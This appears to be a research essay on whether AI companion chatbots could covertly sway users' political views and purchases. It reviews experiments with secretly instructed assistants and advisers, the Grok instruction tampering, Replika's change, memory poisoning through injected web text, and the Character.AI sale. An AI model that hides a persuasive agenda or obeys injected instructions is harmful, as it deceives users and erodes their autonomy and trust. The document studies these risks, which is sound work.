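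A bond may also affect what people do more than what they think. Installing an app is a small favour, and people do favours for friends whose opinions they reject. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. A companion might therefore persuade Maya to sign a petition about the rent law because she doesn't want to disappoint it, without changing her view of the law. That would fit both the success of the scam simulation and the failure of warmth in the flood experiment, but the studies differ too much to establish it.

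Chatbots persuade well without rapport, which is a reason to doubt that rapport has a large effect. In the British political experiments, supplying information seemed to matter most, and deep canvassing did poorly. If people already trust an unfamiliar AI a good deal, a bond with it would add less.

There is fairly good evidence that a warm tone and personal details add little to an AI's persuasiveness in short conversations. There is almost no evidence on bonds built over months, and the scam simulation is too small to settle the question. The case that companions are more dangerous than other chatbots is stronger when it is based on how often and how privately people talk to them than when it is based on the claim that friendship makes their arguments more convincing.

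### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies randomly assigned people to weeks of bonding and then tried to persuade them. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in length. It contains the conversations of 770 Italian adults who debated climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how much their opinion had changed. Researchers could use these ratings to check whether people reported more change in the fourth week than in the first.

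The records cannot show whether a bond caused any increase, because Carrillo and colleagues did not vary how friendly the AI was. The design also gave participants little chance to befriend it. The AI had instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument and never to let them change the subject, and the website encouraged participants to challenge the AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and those who did may have enjoyed arguing.

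A better trial would start with a bonding phase like the one in Kirk and colleagues' trial. For a month, most participants would talk about their lives with a warm companion, while the rest would spend the same amount of time on practical tasks with a cool assistant. The persuasive conversation would come only at the end, on an issue they had not yet discussed. Everyone would receive the same arguments in the same manner, so that only their history with the AI differed.

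Some of the people with a companion would hear the arguments from it, and others would hear them from an unfamiliar chatbot with the same manner and the same notes about the user. If the companion persuaded more, the relationship would have to be the reason, since tone and personal details would be equal. The people with the cool assistant would hear the arguments from it, which would show whether a month of contact is enough to increase persuasion without a bond. A last group would talk to their companion about something neutral, to show how much opinions change without the arguments.

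The cool assistant is also necessary because affection for a companion may transfer to other chatbots. Hwang and colleagues found that companion users soon came to see a new chatbot much as they saw their own. If affection transfers that easily, the companion and the unfamiliar chatbot might persuade equally well even if bonds greatly affect persuasion. Only a comparison with people who had formed no bond, or a much weaker one, would reveal the bond's effect.

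Such a trial would be large but feasible. Suppose that ratings of an issue have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. By the standard formula, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1,090 people.

Asking for opinions both before and after the conversation removes much of the variation between people. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the number of people needed per group falls to 1,090 × (1 − 0.8²), or about 390. Four groups would then need about 1,560 people, fewer than the 2,028 Kirk and colleagues recruited.

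The researchers would also need to measure actions, for instance by inviting participants to sign a real petition, and to ask for their opinions again some months later. In the main comparison, they would have to fix the length of the persuasive conversation. Otherwise, a companion that people enjoyed talking to would have more time to argue. Letting another group talk for as long as they liked would show how much the extra time affects persuasion.

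## Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Even the trial proposed above would not test the delivery premise, which is that an operator could get its message to users like Maya during their usual conversations without driving them away. The researchers would arrange the persuasive conversation themselves, whereas in ordinary life nobody makes Maya discuss the rent law with her companion.

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, which means coming across it and paying some attention, and then they have to accept it. The overall effect depends on both steps, so if half of a chatbot's users receive an argument and 4 in every 100 of those recipients change their minds, the argument changes the minds of 2 in every 100 users.

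Paid survey experiments guarantee the first step, which Simon considers the harder one, so they measure only acceptance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the strong results from studies have not carried over to the real world at all. Tadepalli bases this on a lack of known cases, but researchers have now measured both steps directly.

### How often politics comes up

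Most conversations with chatbots offer no natural opening for a political argument. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 1 in 10,000 the user asked whom or what to vote for.

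The share of conversations about politics rises sharply when people are about to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found a smaller rise, of about 20%, in the share of political conversations around the spring primaries. That analysis used a narrower category that made up about half a percent of conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

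Claude's users may not be typical, since only about 4% of US adults used it in a given week in spring 2026, according to a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos. But data from other chatbots are similar. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million publicly released conversations with ChatGPT and other models and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of it was practical, such as a request for help with an official document.

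Politics came up in 2.6% of conversations in which the user sent one message and 12.4% of those in which the user sent eleven or more. But if every message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of eleven-message conversations would include at least one political message (1 − 0.974¹¹). Long conversations therefore probably contain more politics only because they contain more messages. An hour with a companion would offer more chances for political persuasion than a quick question to an assistant, but those chances would be spread over many messages.

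A chatbot's best opportunity to persuade comes when a user asks for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when a liberal Democrat asked Claude for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, it recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Opinions on these little-known contests should also be easier to change. An operator that argued only when asked would reach few people, but would reach them while they were deciding.

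### An eight-week test

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade users. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from their usual chatbot. For the first four weeks, they used an unmodified version for paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

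The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, without conditions). The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, kept the unmodified assistant. At the end, the group of 632 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

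Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and partly because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. They secretly instructed the assistant to wait for a natural opening, explain the idea, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, and if no opening came up, it was not to mention basic income.

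| Effect in the direction argued | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a hypothetical vote | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The last row counts anyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and everyone else as a no. On every measure, a single open conversation had at least ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

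### Why the effect was so small

Part of the explanation is that many people never received the message. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 40% of the group still had not had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

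When the assistant mentioned the policy, it did not always argue for its assigned side. It often hedged, especially when instructed to oppose the policy. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who heard such an argument because of the instructions was therefore about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51).

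Limited reach cut the effect by a factor of two. If everyone who received the arguments had moved as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51). The actual effect was about five times smaller than that because the arguments had a weaker effect on the people who received them.

The hidden arguments were much shorter. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also asked for opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas a hidden argument might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect of the hidden instructions was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants' own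 behaviour determined who was in that group.

Hidden instructions had a clear effect when people spent a conversation on the subject, so secrecy itself does not seem to have been the main weakness. In a pilot during the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had secret instructions to present social media as good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was about 0.10 three weeks later, and by the final survey it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

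It is less clear whether repetition would have helped. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. The researchers take this as a sign that more exposure would have added little. However, if every persuasive conversation had added equally to the effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Almost no participants received the dozens of reminders that a determined operator might attempt.

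### What users noticed

The hidden instructions slightly hurt the assistant's reputation. Compared with people who had the unmodified version, those in the hidden-persuasion group agreed more that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. These differences are about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale and were barely statistically significant. The open conversation increased the sense of being persuaded far more, by 1.55 standard deviations.

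Neither trust in the assistant nor the number of messages people sent fell detectably. The message counts are weak evidence of whether real users would leave, because participants needed ten conversations a week to earn their $4. The ratings suggest that some real users would leave. A company could raise its subject more often or argue harder, but then more users would notice, as they did when Grok began bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations in 2025.

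The setting made persuasion easier in some ways and harder in others. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue than on basic income, and paying participants and suggesting questions probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade or give them slanted sources. Participants had known the assistant for only four weeks, and the consent form had warned them they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows how long it lasted.

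### What this would mean for 20 million users

Suppose a companion service has 20 million adult users and its operator secretly argues for one side of a referendum. Applying the experiment's estimate of 1 percentage point gives

20,000,000 × 0.01 = 200,000 changed positions.

The interval around the estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. At the low end, 320,000 people would move in the direction opposite to the one intended, and at the high end, 740,000 would move as intended. The more sensitive measure, in standard deviations, suggests a small positive effect, but the hypothetical vote is too coarse to confirm it.

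The calculation makes several assumptions:

- All 20 million can vote in the referendum and use the service throughout the eight weeks.
- They respond as the participants did, although the participants were paid, more Democratic than voters in their states and more politically engaged.
- The issue is as unfamiliar as basic income and comes up as easily in conversation.
- No rival chatbot or campaign pushes back.
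- Everyone votes on the day the persuasion ends, so the effect has no time to fade.

The share of users who hear an argument and the share of the effect that lasts until voting day are both easy to vary. In the experiment, 51% of users heard an argument, which implies an effect of about 2 points on each person reached (1 ÷ 0.51). The table assumes that people who were not reached would have responded in the same way. It also assumes that 40% of the effect remains after a month, based on the British experiments on open persuasion.

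| Users who hear an argument | Effect left on voting day | Changed positions | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 98,000 | −157,000 to 363,000 |
| 25% | 40% | 39,000 | −63,000 to 145,000 |
| 51% | 100% | 200,000 | −320,000 to 740,000 |
| 51% | 40% | 80,000 | −128,000 to 296,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 392,000 | −627,000 to 1,451,000 |
| 100% | 40% | 157,000 | −251,000 to 580,000 |

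Even these figures may be too high for a real campaign. The experimental assistant argued against whatever view each person held, so every participant could have switched sides. A campaign for basic income could win over only people who did not already support it, and about 60% of participants supported it at the start. If the same share of the 20 million did, and the 1-point effect applied only to the rest, the total would fall from 200,000 to 80,000.

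In a referendum with 150 million votes, moving 200,000 people from no to yes would change the margin by about 0.27 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close vote. An operator could get the same result by persuading about 5% of its users to have one open conversation about the policy just before voting, since such conversations raised participants' support by about 21 points. This again assumes that those users would respond like the participants, but people who choose to discuss politics probably have firmer views. Still, a few long conversations with willing users may be more useful to an operator than many passing remarks.

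### How a companion might differ

The experiment used a general assistant, so its result does not settle what a companion could do, especially since users may have known their companion for years rather than weeks. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who did not. We would expect a difference in this direction if trust made companions more persuasive, but chance could easily produce one of this size.

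Unprompted messages could make a larger difference. The economics stories and suggested questions nearly doubled the share of people reached within three weeks, and Velez and colleagues estimate that the same increase would have taken another 11 weeks without them. A companion that starts conversations could reach people more directly. It might ask Maya whether her landlord has written again, which would lead naturally to the rent law.

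Personal conversations also offer chances to persuade that political ones do not. On the experimental platform, 4.5% of conversations were everyday questions about money and work, while 0.3% were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. Someone who tells a companion about debts or a lost job gives it a reason to mention economic policy. That person may have no interest in politics and few firm political opinions.

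But much of what people tell companions has little to do with policy. In the evenings Maya talks mostly about her sister and her job, and a remark about taxation would be jarring while she was describing an argument with her sister. An operator that wanted to avoid suspicion or harm would also have to rule out many conversations because the user was distressed. In the social media pilot, the assistant was instructed to stop advocating whenever a user showed distress. Zhang and colleagues found emotional distress in 61% of the Character.AI conversations with a lot of disclosure, so a companion following that rule would often be unable to advocate.

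Users might also be quicker to resent a hidden agenda in a friend than in a search tool. An attached user might forgive an odd remark or feel betrayed by it, and no experiment has tested which reaction is more common. Existing interviews give only a hint. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), some heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika thought AI might choose political candidates better than people do, while others worried about developers' bias.

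### Sponsored products in conversation

A more ordinary reason for companies to influence users is to sell things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

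Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
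| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The large increase came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, which all five models did about equally well. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and neither did moving from a search page to a chatbot.

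Warnings and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on choices. The 5.7-point difference could be due to chance, but the figures are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. The researchers ran the labelled and hidden versions a few weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two sets are slightly less reliable.

Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but the drop was much smaller than in the political experiment. The hidden version's advantage over neutral descriptions was 13.9 points, about 40% of the 34.4-point advantage without concealment. In the political experiment, hidden persuasion had less than 10% of the effect of an open conversation, or about 19% among the people it reached.

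Salvi and colleagues also found that the chatbots praised nearly all sponsored books, but this praise did not predict who would choose one. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not be what changed people's choices. If they are, a chatbot can promote a product without exaggerating its merits, and users won't detect the promotion by checking the chatbot's claims about that product.

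### Why a purchase may be easier to steer

A user who asks a chatbot for a book recommendation will read the answer, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade them. The user then chooses within minutes, before the effect can fade. In the political experiment, by contrast, the assistant had to work its persuasion into a conversation about something else, and the effect had to last until the final survey.

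The user also has less reason to resist than a voter does. A reader who wants a thriller may be equally happy with any of twenty, while a voter's view of a policy is often tied to a party, a job or friends who would be surprised by a change. Voters also hear opposing campaigns, which book buyers generally don't. The e-book experiment offers some support for this. Participants could give up their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, but participants may have kept their books because they lost little by taking one decent book over another. They might object more to being steered towards a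 bad loan, which the experiment didn't test.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, such as a product with a subscription that was hard to leave. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% of people called one of these advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser.

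Those emotional decisions resemble what people discuss with companions more than basic income or e-books do. A companion with a hidden aim may therefore have more influence over whether Maya makes up with her sister than over how she votes. An operator could use that influence to keep her as a user, since she would have more time for the companion if she avoided her sister.

Choices can also change while beliefs stay the same. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to spend less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their explanations of inflation or their understanding of economics. The AI had no hidden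 aim, and the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues showed that advice alone does not always work. But people who want to know what to do may follow a suggestion without adopting a new opinion.

Commercial steering also fits existing business models better. ChatGPT already carries advertising, although OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) rules out political advertisements for the current election cycle. The same document commits the company to designing ChatGPT so that it does not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users. Applied to shopping, that rule would forbid the selective descriptions that best predicted sponsored choices in the e-book experiment. However, this is a company policy that OpenAI can change. A smaller companion service with high running costs and few subscribers might find it hard to refuse paid recommendations. Once it had built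 a way to promote sponsors' products, it could use it to promote a political candidate with little more than a new line of instructions.

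## Who could turn a companion service to this purpose

Adding that line requires access to the service, so the control premise depends on who has or can get it. The candidates are the operator, a company that buys the service, a government with legal power over the operator, an intruder, and the people who write individual characters.

The people who could turn a companion service to this purpose would not all have the same tools. Changing the companion's instructions takes minutes and affects every user, but it leaves text that an employee might find. Training the model takes longer but leaves no such text. Editing the companion's memory of a user affects only that user. Someone who controls the companion's unprompted messages can decide when it raises a subject.

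| Who | What they could change | What they might gain | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything | Sales, longer use, political favour | Users who leave, staff who object or leak, lawsuits |
| Buyer | Everything, once the sale closes | The same, plus years of stored conversations | Conditions on the sale, then the same restraints as any operator |
| Government | Whatever it can make the operator change | Support at home, influence abroad | Courts, the press, an operator willing to refuse |
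| Intruder | Often one user's memory, rarely everyone's instructions | Money, disruption, influence for a client | Security measures and the risk of discovery |
| Character maker | One character's personality and opening message | An audience or customers | Moderation and the operator's own instructions |

### Operators and their staff

An operator's instructions can quickly change what a chatbot talks about. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, began answering posts about baseball and streaming services with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions early that morning without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political subject. The company did not name the person. Musk had often promoted the same claim, which made people suspicious but doesn't prove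 who made the change. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed an employee for instructing Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

If xAI's account is right, a single insider could put a political message into a chatbot with millions of users without the company deciding to do so. Owners and executives are therefore not the only people who could use a companion service for mass influence.

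The change lasted only hours because Grok brought up South Africa regardless of the subject, in public replies that thousands of people could compare. A companion that waited for a suitable moment in a private chat would be much harder to catch. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions and promising stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. Outsiders can search the published instructions for a suspicious line, but they have to trust that the company uses that version, and the instructions would not reveal changes made through training.

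Replika is a better example of how attached users react to a sudden change. In February 2023 Luka, the company that makes it, blocked erotic roleplay with its companions, which some subscribers had paid for. Companions that had been affectionate the week before now changed the subject. Users wrote that their partner had turned cold or that Luka had lobotomised it, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the January version.

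The protest partly worked within about two months. But users noticed the change at once and hated it, because it affected what they were attached to. If an operator left the affection alone and changed only what the companion said about a candidate, users would have much less to notice. Luka was also restricting its companions, not using them to persuade anyone, so the episode cannot show whether attached users would forgive a political agenda.

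### Governments

Around the time of Replika's change, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Many users suspected the order had caused the change, though it is unclear how much it contributed. Either way, a government can put pressure on an operator by threatening to cut it off from the country's users. The Italian authority acted openly and gave its reasons, but another government could make its demands in private.

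Some governments already control what chatbots say about politics. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Persuading people would take more than censorship, but a government that can make an operator remove answers can presumably also make it add them. If the operator has users abroad, the government could reach them through a product they already like, without the fake identities that state-run campaigns usually rely on. A company whose staff and servers are all in one country would find it hard to refuse that country's government, while a company with offices elsewhere can at least threaten to leave.

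### Intruders and character makers

An intruder who stole an engineer's login could do whatever that engineer could do. But the intruder would probably have to stay hidden for weeks to sway many people, and the operator could undo any changes to the companion as soon as it noticed them. Stealing the chats for blackmail would take only one session and bring a quicker reward.

Smaller attacks don't require access to the company's systems. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user, which then affected later conversations. An attacker has to get the text to each user's chatbot, so the method is better suited to targeting a particular official or executive than to swaying a population.

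People who create characters could use a companion service for mass influence without breaking into it. Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to. Some reach a very large audience. The BBC reported in January 2024 that a character called Psychologist, created by a student in New Zealand, had exchanged 78 million messages with users in about a year. A political group could publish one or even fifty sympathetic characters that favor a party, at almost no cost. But these would have to compete with millions of other characters for attention, and the operator could delete them at any time. The group also couldn't retrain the model or search other users' chats for people likely to agree.

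### The sale of Character.AI

Someone who wants all of an operator's powers can buy the service. Bradbury's *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (2026) notes that Character.AI was once worth more than $1 billion. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the company's losses at $8 million to $9 million a month.

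Character.AI still had a devoted audience. According to a Justice Department filing cited in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, it has 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spend two hours a day on the platform. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that a bank began looking for a buyer or investor in August 2025 and approached about 28 parties. The product and its users impressed them, but fear of the lawsuits and regulators deterred them, and the search produced only one offer, which the company could not use.

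Disney then agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. It did not want the app or the chat histories, but it planned to hire most of the staff, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

The app went to a different bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose the company's $10 million offer as the opening bid. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists the assets, which included the website and apps, the AI models, the brand, users' accounts and chats, and advertising data. With these, a buyer could change the companions' instructions and stored memories, retrain the models and send messages to users.

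*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values its bid at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Another company, Immersive Holdings, will be entitled to buy the app if the deal falls through.

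Smirks and Pangs, the buyer, signed a contract in November that placed few limits on what it could do. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), Rijo reports that the buyer made no commitment on privacy or safety after the sale. The contract also called for a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users for consent again and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. The final terms may differ. Character.AI's announcement says the buyer is committed to maintaining high safety and privacy standards, but that statement is much weaker than a condition in the court order would be.

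In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), nothing in the proposed terms limited how the buyer could use the data, and the buyer could pass it to a new owner without telling users or the court. The contract also allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. The US government has treated foreign ownership of intimate data as a security risk before, pressing the Chinese company Kunlun in 2019 to sell the dating app Grindr.

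Users had reason to expect their conversations to stay private. The Justice Department filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot describing itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promising to share nothing without permission. But the company's privacy policy, which it had updated in July while looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if it sold the business. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley quotes, thinks a buyer would inherit the old policy but could change its practices if users agreed, perhaps in return for some incentive. The attorneys general read the November terms as freeing the buyer from the policy altogether. The court could settle the matter by adding conditions to its order, separate from any requirements in laws on companion data.

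Character.AI now says that no under-18 accounts, or data associated with them, will go to Smirks and Pangs. The company did not say in its announcement whether it will delete them. The exclusion also depends on knowing who is under 18. In 2025, the company stopped minors from having open-ended conversations, which gave teenagers a reason to lie about their age. The accounts of those who lied successfully would presumably transfer as adults' accounts. Character.AI also trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a child's chats would not by itself remove what a model had learned from them. The attorneys general asked the court to keep models trained on sensitive data out of the sale.

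By 5 December 2026 the court had not decided whether to approve the sale, but it had approved the auction rules and accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder. It had also ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to advise on any transfer of user data, as Nguyen reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The sale hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. The judge could still block the transfer of user data or attach conditions to it.

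There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs or Octave Advisors intends to use the service for politics or manipulation. Character.AI says the buyer wants to keep the platform running, and investors often buy bankrupt companies hoping to make them profitable. But the case shows that a company can sell control over a base of emotionally attached users. The winning bidder was less than three weeks old, and it bid about $2.70 per monthly user.

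### Whether manipulation is bad business

A common objection is that no sensible company would manipulate its users, because they would leave and stop paying. These cases give it some support. Luka had to bring back the old Replika for existing users, and xAI had to explain itself in public. Character.AI's legal troubles deterred nearly every buyer. Even the restrained assistant in the eight-week experiment made people slightly less willing to keep using it.

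But in each of the three real cases, people could see what had gone wrong. Replika's users lost a partner overnight, Grok's outbursts were public, and parents sued Character.AI over the deaths of their children. A companion that mentioned a candidate's failings now and then would leave no comparable evidence, and few users would know they had anything to complain about.

The objection doesn't account for another effect of the lawsuits against Character.AI, which helped reduce the price of a service once worth over $1 billion to little more than 3% of that. The prospect of such losses should deter an operator that wants to make money, but once they have happened, the service is cheaper for the next owner, who may want it for something other than profit.

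Even at that price, buying a companion service to win a single vote would be a poor investment. Suppose that 5 million of Character.AI's monthly users could vote in a referendum. At the eight-week experiment's estimate of 1 percentage point, two months of hidden persuasion would change 50,000 positions. The winning bid plus two months of losses at the old rate comes to about $49 million, so each changed position would cost

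$49,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $980.

Even if the effect were 3.7 points, the top of the experiment's interval, each persuaded voter would cost about $265, compared with the estimate of $100 that Simon cites for traditional campaigning. This comparison somewhat overstates the buyer's cost, because the buyer could reuse or resell the service afterwards. Open conversations with willing users might also work much better than hidden remarks. Still, a campaign with $49 million would probably do better to spend it on canvassers and advertisements.

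Someone who already owns a companion service can add a political instruction at almost no cost beyond the lost subscriptions of users who notice and leave. If the owner also has, say, a large government contract up for renewal, a minister's goodwill could easily be worth more than those subscriptions. Commercial self-interest is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the companion service is its owner's main business, but a weak one when the owner has more valuable interests elsewhere.

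## Fake personas, coordinated campaigns and group capture

An owner who changes the minds of scattered users influences a population only if those changes add up to a collective effect. The aggregation premise is that they do. This could happen in an election, which counts private choices, or in a group whose members act on what they believe the others think.

Suppose Maya belongs to an online tenants' group of 400 people that will soon decide whether to support the rent law. Someone who wants the group to oppose it could try to influence members one at a time through their AI companions. They could also join under false names to make opposition look popular. If many members were attached to the same AI, its maker could use that attachment to get them to act together.

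### Coordination and capture

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading others about who runs them. Facebook popularised the term in 2018, partly because it let the company remove accounts for deception without ruling on whether their posts were true. Fifty landlords who post the same message under their own names are coordinating but not hiding who they are, which is ordinary campaigning. A landlord who poses as a tenant is deceiving others but may be acting alone. A firm that runs thirty accounts, each posing as a different tenant, is both coordinating the accounts and deceiving people about who runs them.

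Group capture means gaining lasting control over what a group takes to be its shared view, or over how it acts. It differs from winning an argument. If the landlords convince Maya's group that the law would reduce the supply of flats, a member who finds better figures next month can reopen the question. In a captured group, whoever had control could prevent that by deleting the figures or burying them under replies from invented tenants. Capture doesn't require fake accounts, since a moderator could do it openly, and most fake accounts don't achieve it.

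A companion with a hidden political instruction differs from the usual coordinated inauthentic behaviour because it involves no fake accounts for a platform to find. Each user talks to one system under its real brand name.

One operator pushing many chatbot users the same way would shift a vote far more than the same number of people changing their minds independently. Suppose a million users discuss a referendum with their chatbots and 10,000 of them switch sides. If they switch independently and each is equally likely to go either way, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical net gain for one side is about √10,000, or 100 people. If the operator pushes all 10,000 to the same side, the net gain is 10,000.

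### The same slant in many private conversations

The owner of a companion service could create such a slant with one instruction. Outsiders can also influence what chatbots say by publishing material that the chatbots find when they search the web. This works best on subjects that news outlets have barely covered, which researchers call data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Each model gave 128 answers on contested topics and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of them. The rate for ordinary political questions is probably much lower, because the testers chose subjects with little other coverage.

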